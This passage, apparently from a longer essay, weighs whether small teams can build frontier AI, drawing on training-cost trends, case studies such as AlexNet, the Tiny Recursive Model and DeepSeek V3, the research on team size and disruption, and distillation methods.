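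The photographs used to train AlexNet were much more expensive. ImageNet's organisers had recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label 15 million images, and the three-person AlexNet team got the labelled images for free. AlexNet therefore supports the idea premise much better than the labour premise.

"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" correctly predicted that its results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Google bought the authors' company within months, for $44 million according to the newsletter EC. A Google team won the ImageNet contest in 2014, and a Microsoft team won in 2015 with an error rate below 4%. Microsoft's winning paper had four authors, so the leading teams were still small, but they now worked for very rich companies.

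Eight researchers at such a company, Google, developed the Transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reports that they trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The smaller model took 12 hours to train. The larger one took three and a half days and beat every earlier system at translating English into German. Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that the Transformer paper's experiments used 4×10^19 FLOP in total, about $80 of computing at today's prices.

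A year later, Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI, including Sutskever, trained the first GPT, a Transformer with 117 million parameters, to predict the next word in some 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained it a little further on each of 12 language tests and set records on nine. Training took a month on eight GPUs, and the same computing would cost about $170 today.

OpenAI needed two more years and nearly 4,000 times the compute to get from there to GPT-3. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing. GPT-4 took about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3.

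A few people can find an idea that changes the field, and they may need very little computing power to do it. But only the AlexNet team worked outside a well-funded AI organisation. The history does support another of Byrnes's claims, that a large laboratory can fail to recognise the value of its own work. Google invented the Transformer, and OpenAI did more with it, but only because OpenAI raised a great deal of money. Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet and first GPT papers, now runs Safe Superintelligence.

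### The Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model, a more recent case, is a better test of whether one person can still compete. Jolicoeur-Martineau built it at Samsung's Montreal laboratory and presented it in *Less is More* (October 2025). It has 7 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as DeepSeek's R1, and it beat R1 and several other large language models on ARC-AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that *Less is More* won the 2025 first prize for papers.

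ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, are sets of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply that rule to a new grid.

The model works with three things: the puzzle, its current answer and a set of working notes, which are just numbers. It goes through these steps:

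1. It updates its notes six times, each time using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous notes.
2. It uses the notes to revise the answer.
3. It does steps 1 and 2 three times in all. During training, the program then compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights.
4. It starts again from the revised answer and notes, for up to 16 rounds.

The same two-layer network does all of this. It runs seven times per pass, with three passes in each of 16 rounds. That makes 336 runs, so the calculation is as deep as a 672-layer network's. But the model has too few parameters to memorise its small training set easily. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers and cut the repetitions to match, accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She suspects that the larger network overfits, but says she has no theory of why repetition helps so much.

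Jolicoeur-Martineau started from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-parameter system. The paper introducing it justified its design by comparing it to the brain. ARC Prize found that the hierarchy contributed little, and that most of the benefit came from correcting the answer repeatedly. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the hierarchy and got better results with a quarter of the parameters. This is only one case, but it slightly weakens the hope that studying the brain will show researchers what to build.

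Training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100s, which would cost around $860 at $3 per GPU-hour. The table compares the result with those of the large models of the time and a current one.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model, October 2025 | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
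| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4 with custom software | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Undisclosed | – | 95.8% |

The Astra figure comes from ARC Prize, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The other figures come from Jolicoeur-Martineau, who tested her own model on the public puzzles, so small differences between rows mean little.

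Even in 2025, the tiny model was well behind Grok 4. The best result in her comparison came from Grok 4 running with custom software written by the programmer Jeremy Berman. That was also a small effort, but it relied on a model that xAI had paid for.

The Tiny Recursive Model is also very far from general. It learned only from ARC-style puzzles, and it can't read a question or write a sentence. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 variants of each puzzle by swapping colours and by turning, flipping or shifting the grids, and the model's final answer is its most common one across the variants. It also learns a separate label for every variant of every puzzle, so it needs further training before it can attempt an entirely new puzzle. Sudoku and mazes each needed their own network, and the design that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes. Large language models may also have trained on puzzles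 like these, but a single large language model can also write software and prove theorems.

Other researchers have developed the idea further, for example in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026). It may yet become part of something larger, but so far it shows that one person can beat some very expensive models at a narrow task for under $1,000 in final training costs. Thirteen months later, the best large model had nearly solved the harder test, and there is no public sign that OpenAI needed her method to do it.

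### Do small teams disrupt?

Four well-known papers are a hand-picked sample. In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, tried to answer the question with more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They scored each one by looking at what later work cited:

disruption = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

Here *A* is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *C* is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means every one of these works cites the paper without its references, and −1 means every one cites both. If six later works cite only the paper, three cite both and one cites only the references, the score is (6 − 3)/10, or 0.3.

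The 2017 preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* reports that as teams grow from one to fifty people, disruption falls by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers controlled for subject and compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes.

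The pattern for papers did not hold consistently in computing and engineering, because the data covered only journals and researchers in those fields publish mostly at conferences. AlexNet and the Transformer, for example, were both introduced in conference papers.

Critics also object to the measure itself. Larger teams cite more references, and when a paper has a longer reference list, later authors who cite the paper are more likely to cite something on its list too, which lowers its score. Alexander Petersen and colleagues found that the advantage of small teams reversed once they adjusted for this. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen's group had counted only five years of citations, and that the original pattern returned with ten years or more.

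That defence has looked weaker since October 2026. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, analysed 47 million papers and randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length. Disruption then rose with team size, even over 30 years of citations. They also proposed a new score that compares a paper with one reference at a time. This score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it separates prize-winning papers from ordinary ones far better than the old score.

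The new score is also flawed because it depends heavily on a paper's fame. Suppose that 10,000 papers cite a famous paper, 500 cite one of its references, and 100 cite both. The score for that reference is 0.94. If only ten papers cited the first paper, and one of them also cited the reference, the score would be 0.02. Prize-winning papers are famous, so almost any measure that rises with citations would pick them out. Huang and Xie also don't claim that adding authors causes disruption, and they didn't examine patents or software. For now, the 2019 result is too fragile to count for much in an argument about AGI.

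### How much computing a new method takes

Barnett listed 36 training methods that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used, and estimated how much compute went into the paper that introduced each one. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2, which would cost roughly $4,000 today. For example, Noam Shazeer was the only author of the paper that introduced SwiGLU, a small change to the Transformer that Llama 3 uses, and his experiments would now cost about $1,100.

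But 29 of the 36 methods came from industry, although many universities could have afforded the experiments. Developers tend to cite their own work, which may partly explain this. The experiments are also getting more expensive, with the compute behind a typical method growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median 2028 method, among those that need much compute, will take 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $2 million.

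Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so inventors usually used more computing than he counted. But researchers with plenty of computing have little reason to conserve it, and a poor team might manage with less.

Small experiments are enough only if a good idea shows its advantage at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. In a small test, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to reach the same performance. They estimate that the advantage was about 350-fold at the scale of 2023, though they extrapolated this from models with under 30 million parameters. A team with one GPU would surely have noticed an eightfold gain, even though it would have missed most of the Transformer's value.

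Other advances need a lot of computing power. DeepMind's 2022 advice on how to balance model size and training data makes little difference in small models, and Barnett estimates that the experiments behind it took 10^23 FLOP, or about $200,000 of computing at today's prices.

### Who gains from a published idea

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of a better method. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance, because it costs less. The performance effect is that everyone can get better performance for the same money. If a method makes training twice as efficient for everyone, a small team improves but a large laboratory keeps its lead.

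If a better algorithm helps more at larger scale, it widens the lead of developers with more compute. By Gundlach's numbers, the Transformer widened the gap between a very small developer and a large one more than fortyfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm gives no benefit until its owner has enough compute to use it. Nobody has measured this effect well in current models, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves that to future work.

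Nous Research is a venture-funded American laboratory much smaller than OpenAI. Its recent paper *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* describes a change to the first 20 to 40% of training. Instead of reading single tokens, the model reads the average of each bundle of neighbouring tokens and predicts which tokens the next bundle contains, ignoring their order. The largest test used bundles of 16. Training then returns to normal, and the finished model has the same design as one trained the usual way.

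In the largest test, a model with 10 billion parameters reached a slightly lower final loss than an ordinary one, using 4,768 hours of B200 time instead of 12,311. At the median price of $5.45 an hour, that would cost $26,000 instead of $67,000. Nous ran this test only once, on at most 64 GPUs, and hasn't tried the method at frontier scale. The change takes only a few lines of code, so any laboratory can copy it. Saving $41,000 would help a small team, but the same proportional saving on a $1.2 billion training run would be more than $700 million.

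The faster run used about twice as much text, a drawback that might favour small teams. A small team can't afford to process all the text on the web anyway, so it loses nothing, but a large laboratory that is running short of good text might find the method useless or even harmful.

Still, most ideas that small teams publish probably help large laboratories more than the teams themselves. The laboratories can read all of this work while keeping many of their own methods secret. The main exception Pilz and colleagues identify is a task on which performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have had almost nothing left to gain and everyone else has caught up. If AGI means doing most of the intellectual work a person can, it is also a fixed level, and followers could reach it as costs fall, even if the large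 laboratories were far beyond it by then.

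## How far training costs have fallen

A small team that wants to match an existing system can wait for training to get cheaper, so its prospects depend on how fast costs fall. Published rates of decline range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year. The range is so wide partly because people use "cost" to mean at least three different things.

For any given ability, the training cost and the running cost have both fallen steeply for years. The training cost is what a developer pays to produce a model with that ability, and the running cost is what someone pays for answers of that quality once the model exists. The frontier cost, which is what a leading laboratory pays to produce a model better than any before it, has risen steeply.

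### GPT-2 for $48

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in a week, using computing that cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released *nanochat*, a free program for training small language models, in 2025. Its leaderboard ranks training runs by how quickly they produce a model that beats GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests, using one machine with eight H100 GPUs. Karpathy puts the cost of the machine at about $24 an hour.

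| Date in 2026 | Hours | Cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | Some arithmetic at 8-bit precision, and a slightly deeper model |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | More text processed before each adjustment of the weights |
| 4 March | 2.02 | $48 | A different dataset, from Nvidia |

Between 2019 and January 2026 the cost fell by a factor of 43,000/73, or about 590. Over seven years, the yearly factor is

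590^(1/7) ≈ 2.5

The March run raises it to 2.6. Someone willing to use a machine that the provider can take back at any moment might pay only $15.

Most of the saving came from needing less compute. OpenAI's run took an estimated 2×10^21 FLOP, and Karpathy puts his at about 4×10^19, a fiftieth as much. The remaining factor of 12 came from cheaper compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.75 a year, and the price of compute by about 1.4 a year.

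During the five weeks on the leaderboard, changing the dataset cut training time by 27%, while the two earlier changes together cut it by 9%. The $48 doesn't include Nvidia's work preparing the dataset or any failed experiments. Karpathy's routine is to change something in the code, train a small model for about five minutes and see whether the change helped. Anyone who downloads the finished recipe gets the results of those trials for free.

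GPT-2 is also a very modest target. Karpathy compares talking to his version with talking to a kindergartener. But the cost of reaching two other targets fell at a similar or slightly faster rate. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 3.8-fold fall each year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what it had cost two years earlier, a 3.2-fold fall each year. Both periods were short, and Mosaic's began right after the original model appeared, when there was probably more inefficiency to remove. A 2.5- to 3-fold fall each year seems a reasonable summary.

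The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the compute needed to catch up with existing models. A reader objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had apparently used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those models, the reader expected a rate close to earlier estimates. This is a good objection to using 60-fold as a general rate, but a follower trying to match an inefficiently trained model will still catch up faster.

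### The price of an answer

Running costs have fallen much faster than training costs. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

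Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, the full report for the research group Epoch AI, expresses the same rate as a fall of 47% a quarter. The rate ranges from 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. It also slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a score is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

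These are all prices of answers, so we can infer very little from them about who can afford to train a model. We can't tell from the price of a question to GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, what OpenAI spent on training it. Developers can even make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, as when they train a small model on far more text than usual. They can also save on training by spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that letting models reason at length before answering improved them about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute (pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), but such models cost much more to run.

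Even as a measure of prices, 13-fold is disputable. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from about 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for model quality. It fell by 0.73 log points a year, or only about 2-fold. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Part of the difference is probably that Zhu followed the whole market while Roodman looked for the best bargain. The choice of tests also matters, since the index moved by 0.49 log points a year when Zhu dropped tests that models might have seen during training.

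Low running costs do help a lone researcher who uses somebody else's model. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU trailed the frontier by a year or less. No lone researcher could have trained the frontier models of a year earlier.

### The bill at the frontier

Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Three months' rental of the 100,000 GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1.2 billion at posted prices. If that is roughly right, the largest training runs have become 260 times as expensive in six years, or about 2.5 times as expensive each year. The cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability has fallen at about the same rate.

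Training compute hasn't risen steadily. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 because the company was focusing on post-training. In this later stage of training, much of it done through reinforcement learning, a model that can already predict text learns to solve problems and follow instructions.

The training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the pay of research staff, including shares, made up 29 to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. Energy made up only 2 to 6%, and chips and other hardware made up most of the rest. At some companies, experiments cost more than the final training runs. Josh You, who studies AI companies' spending, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about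 $5 billion on research and training. Less than half of that $5 billion went on the final training runs of released models.

The sums have grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this presumably pays for running Claude for customers, so it isn't the cost of one model. A company that wants its own data centres has to pay for them long before it has a model to sell. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

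A team with $1 million a year had about 1/430 of Anthropic's computing budget in 2023, and would have about 1/40,000 at Anthropic's late-2026 spending rate.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The most famous counterexample to these sums is DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report counted 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and assumed a rent of $2 an hour, for a total cost of $5.576 million. About 2.66 million of the hours were spent training the model to predict text, 119,000 training it to handle longer documents, and only 5,000 on post-training.

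DeepSeek disclosed that the figure excludes its earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and data. DeepSeek had its own cluster of 2,048 H800s rather than renting the chips by the hour. The cluster would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

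The $5.6 million covers one training run, so it should be compared with the cost of another model's final run. Some people instead compared it with the billions that American companies were spending overall. DeepSeek's run was impressively cheap even next to other models' final runs.

The number is still useful for estimating what a follower would spend, because DeepSeek published its methods in detail. Another competent team could skip many of the experiments and spend closer to the cost of the final run. Time alone hasn't lowered that cost. At the late-2026 median price of $3.39 an hour, the same number of hours on H100s would cost about $9.5 million.

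DeepSeek later reported that it spent $294,000 on the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, its reasoning model. This was in addition to the cost of V3 itself.

### How long a small team waits

Pilz and colleagues use an example to show how falling training costs spread a new capability. They imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some capability X. The first improvement in efficiency lets the large investor train one, the next lets the company do so, and another lets the individual. By then the large investor has used the same improvements to build a considerably better model. They conclude that large investors usually reach new capabilities first and everyone else gets them later.

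The example makes three assumptions that the paper acknowledges are false: that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at once, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Large companies have increased their budgets much faster than anyone else, they keep many of their methods secret, and some design their own chips, all of which widens the gap. But small teams can rent access to strong models, download open ones or train on their outputs, so they don't have to wait for training costs to fall.

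For a team that does train its own model from scratch, the wait is easy to estimate. If a capability costs *C* to train today and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will cost *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years. A team with a budget of *B* can afford it when the cost has fallen to *B*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln(*r*)

A fall from $1 billion to $1 million is a factor of 1,000, whose natural logarithm is 6.9. If costs fall 2.5-fold a year, ln(*r*) is 0.92 and the wait is about 7.5 years. If they fall threefold a year, the wait is 6.3 years. The table also starts from $1 billion and gives the wait for three budgets, the largest of which is the amount Keen Technologies raised.

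| Yearly fall in training cost | $100,000 | $1 million | $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold: only chips improve, doubling in value every two years | 27 years | 20 years | 11 years |
| 1.75-fold: only methods and data improve, as for GPT-2 | 16 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 10 years | 7.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 3-fold | 8.4 years | 6.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 60-fold: the LessWrong figure | 2.2 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |

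The wait doesn't depend much on the starting cost. If the capability costs $10 billion and costs fall 2.5-fold a year, a team has to wait another 2.5 years. The rate of decline matters far more, and since 2024 better chips have added almost nothing to it, because rents have risen about as fast as chips have improved. If that continues, 12 years is a better estimate than 7.5 for a team with $1 million.

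Putting Epoch AI's 13-fold fall in running costs into this formula would give 2.7 years, but that would mistakenly use the price of a model's answers to predict the cost of training one.

The formula applies to a fixed target, but the frontier moves. Suppose the cost of training a frontier model keeps rising 2.5-fold a year while the cost of any given ability falls 2.5-fold. Next year's best model will then cost $2.5 billion, and a team with $1 million will have to wait 8.5 years to match it, compared with 7.5 years for today's. Models that the large laboratories release one year apart will come within the small team's reach two years apart. Frontier costs can't rise that fast for long, since another seven years would push a training run above $600 billion. But even if spending stopped growing now, the small team would stay 7.5 years behind.

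Better methods could shorten the wait if a small team had them and the large laboratories didn't. In *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for such advantages in 809 models from 2022 to 2025. They found that some developers are clearly more efficient than others, but that greater training compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Proprietary methods matter more for models behind the frontier.

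### Do small models gain as much?

The waiting-time formula holds only if efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to doubt. They estimate that better algorithms made training about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 for a model trained with 1.3×10^22 FLOP. For one trained with 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

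The smaller amount of compute in this comparison is far below what a small team can afford. At $3 an hour for an H100, 10^16 FLOP costs about two cents. The larger amount, at which the gains were enormous, costs about $26,000, and a team with $1 million can afford nearly 40 times as much. So a funded small team gets most of the benefit of past algorithms. That could change if the next important methods help only above, say, 10^25 FLOP.

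Scale dependence would also make costs fall quickly at first and then more slowly, because methods that work best at large scale help less as the cost approaches a small team's budget. Suppose the cost of a billion-dollar model fell threefold a year until it reached $30 million, and after that only chips improved, with their performance per dollar doubling every two years. The first stage would take 3.2 years and the second nearly 10, so a team with $1 million would wait 13 years, compared with 6.3 if the threefold annual fall continued. This example is deliberately pessimistic, since there is no evidence that algorithms stop helping at $30 million.

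The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year over this period, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this growth, rather than the passing of time, may have produced much of the measured yearly gain in efficiency. In their example, a series of ever larger models all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The series seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with the older LSTM design, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold throughout, so the yearly gain by that comparison is zero. Small teams already use Transformers, so they can't gain again from switching to them.

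GPT-2 is some evidence on the other side, because it was also a Transformer and the compute needed to match it still fell about 50-fold in seven years. Better data and training methods must have produced much of that drop, although nobody knows how wasteful OpenAI's original run was. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test datasets, and their study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. Reinforcement learning may well depend on scale in its own way.

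### OpenAI's loss curve

The newest evidence on training concerns frontier models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for setting safety standards, and he accepted that publishing it would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

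Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the 13 published models for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Loss is measured as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so the typical *p* used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

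The data are open to doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

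If the break is real, its meaning for small teams depends on its cause. A lower loss can come from more compute, which only a rich company can buy, or from better methods, which may eventually reach everyone. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that both contributed. On this fairly mundane account, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and had a lot of unused computing capacity to scale into. The fast fall would then be partly delayed progress and should slow down again. Nothing OpenAI has published separates the contribution of compute from that of better methods, so we can't tell from the data whether *r* has risen.

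Loss also leaves out much of what makes current models good. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, although their losses differed little. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning.

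Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, published his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and made the same point about reinforcement learning. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's loss, and the companies used different data. According to Techkoll, two broad indices of capability show no corresponding change in trend. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so their scores can rise while their loss hardly changes.

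Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to find them. Such methods could considerably shorten the wait for small teams, but only once those teams have them. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. They think efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees change jobs.

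## Copying strong models: distillation and open weights

If training costs keep falling 2.5-fold a year, a team with $1 million that starts from scratch will wait about seven and a half years before it can train an equal of today's billion-dollar model. Hardly any team has to start from scratch. A team that can put questions to a strong model can train a weaker one on the answers, a method known as distillation. It can also download a model whose developer has published the weights. Both options shorten the wait to months, but they require somebody else to build the original model first.

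### How distillation works

Researchers call the strong model the teacher and the model they are training the student. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put a large number of questions to the teacher and save its answers, along with its probabilities if they are available.
2. Throw out bad answers, such as wrong solutions and programs that don't run.
3. Train the student to match the rest.
4. Test the student, including on tasks unlike the collected ones.

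Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name and its classic form in 2015. For each token *v* that could come next, let *q*(*v*) be the teacher's probability and *p*(*v*) the student's. Training minimises

loss = −Σ *q*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 70, 20 and 10%. A student that considers them equally likely has a loss of 1.10. A student that matches the teacher exactly has a loss of 0.80, and no student can get below that. Hinton's group also flattened both sets of probabilities with a setting called temperature, so that the less likely options would count for more. A temperature of 2 turns 70, 20 and 10% into 52, 28 and 20%. Where they knew the correct answers, they added the ordinary training loss on those as a second term.

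An outsider copying a commercial model usually sees only its text. The student then learns from the single token *y* that the teacher wrote, and the loss becomes −ln *p*(*y*). If the teacher samples its tokens from *q*, this averages out to the classic loss over many samples, so the student is still trained toward the same target. But it gets much less information from each example. One answer shows that the teacher chose the first token, but not that it gave the others probabilities of 20% and 10%.

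### Alpaca

In March 2023 a group at Stanford showed how cheap text-only distillation could be. They used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on this text for three hours on eight GPUs, for less than $100. The resulting model, Alpaca, seemed about as good as the OpenAI model, winning 90 comparisons to 89 in the group's own blind test.

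Two months later Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley published "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs". They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT output. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on automatic tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, these models did almost no better than the base models they started from, except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which was mostly what the crowdworkers judged. Using a better base model improved results much more than adding imitation data, which hardly helped.

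### A thousand worked solutions

Training on a strong model's answers works better than the Berkeley result suggested when those answers include the reasoning. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions with worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models, and picked out 1,000 that were hard, varied and well written. They used these to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and called the result s1. The training raised the model's score on a 30-question American mathematics exam from 8 to 15. Training on all 59,000 solutions gave a score of 16, and training on a random 1,000 gave 11. s1's score rose to 17 when the program made it reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

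Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $21 at $3 per GPU-hour. But Alibaba had trained the base model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5×10^24 FLOP and would cost $7 million today. The thousand solutions probably taught s1 to reason at length and check some of its work, using mathematics it had already absorbed, since they were too few to have taught it much mathematics.

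In January 2025, DeepSeek did the same thing on a larger scale, training six smaller models on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model, R1. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the exam that Muennighoff's group used, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a base model of the same size for more than 10,000 steps using reinforcement learning without a teacher, and it scored only 47%. For a team with a small model, copying a stronger one was therefore cheaper and worked better than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek added that going beyond the existing limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

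### Training on the student's own answers

Imitation works less well for long answers, because the student always continues the teacher's text in training but has to continue its own in use. If each token has a 0.1% chance of containing a mistake that the student never learned to recover from, the student has a 37% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without one and almost no chance of writing 10,000.

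The remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher only marks it. For each position in the student's text, training minimises

loss = Σ *p*(*v*) ln [*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)]

which is zero when the two models agree. If the student gave a 50% probability to the token it wrote and the teacher gives that token 1%, the training signal is ln(0.01/0.5), or −3.9, and the student becomes less likely to write it again. The teacher's marks aren't always good. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a capable teacher can mislead once the student has made a wrong start. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities for text that somebody else wrote, which anyone can compute with an open model but which sellers of closed models rarely provide. Variants that work from text alone, according to *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation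 via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026), make do with sampled answers or a score for the whole response.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi, used several teachers at once. The researchers trained three copies of a 30-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, each in a single subject: mathematics, following instructions or fixing software. These three specialists then scored the output of a fourth copy to train it. In every subject, the fourth copy closed 91 to 95% of the gap between the starting model and the specialist. On real software bugs, for example, its score rose from 35.8% to 50.4%, compared with 51.2% for the specialist.

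Ma and colleagues then replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger model that was better at mathematics, and the student got worse. It had scored 54.5% on a 2026 exam before distillation. Its own specialist raised the score to 65.3%, but the larger model lowered it to 51.6%, or to 0.4% with a different version of the loss. They attribute this to the distance between the two models, because a teacher that assigns low probability to nearly everything the student writes gives it little useful guidance. Plain imitation doesn't fail this way, and R1's students did well with a teacher from another company.

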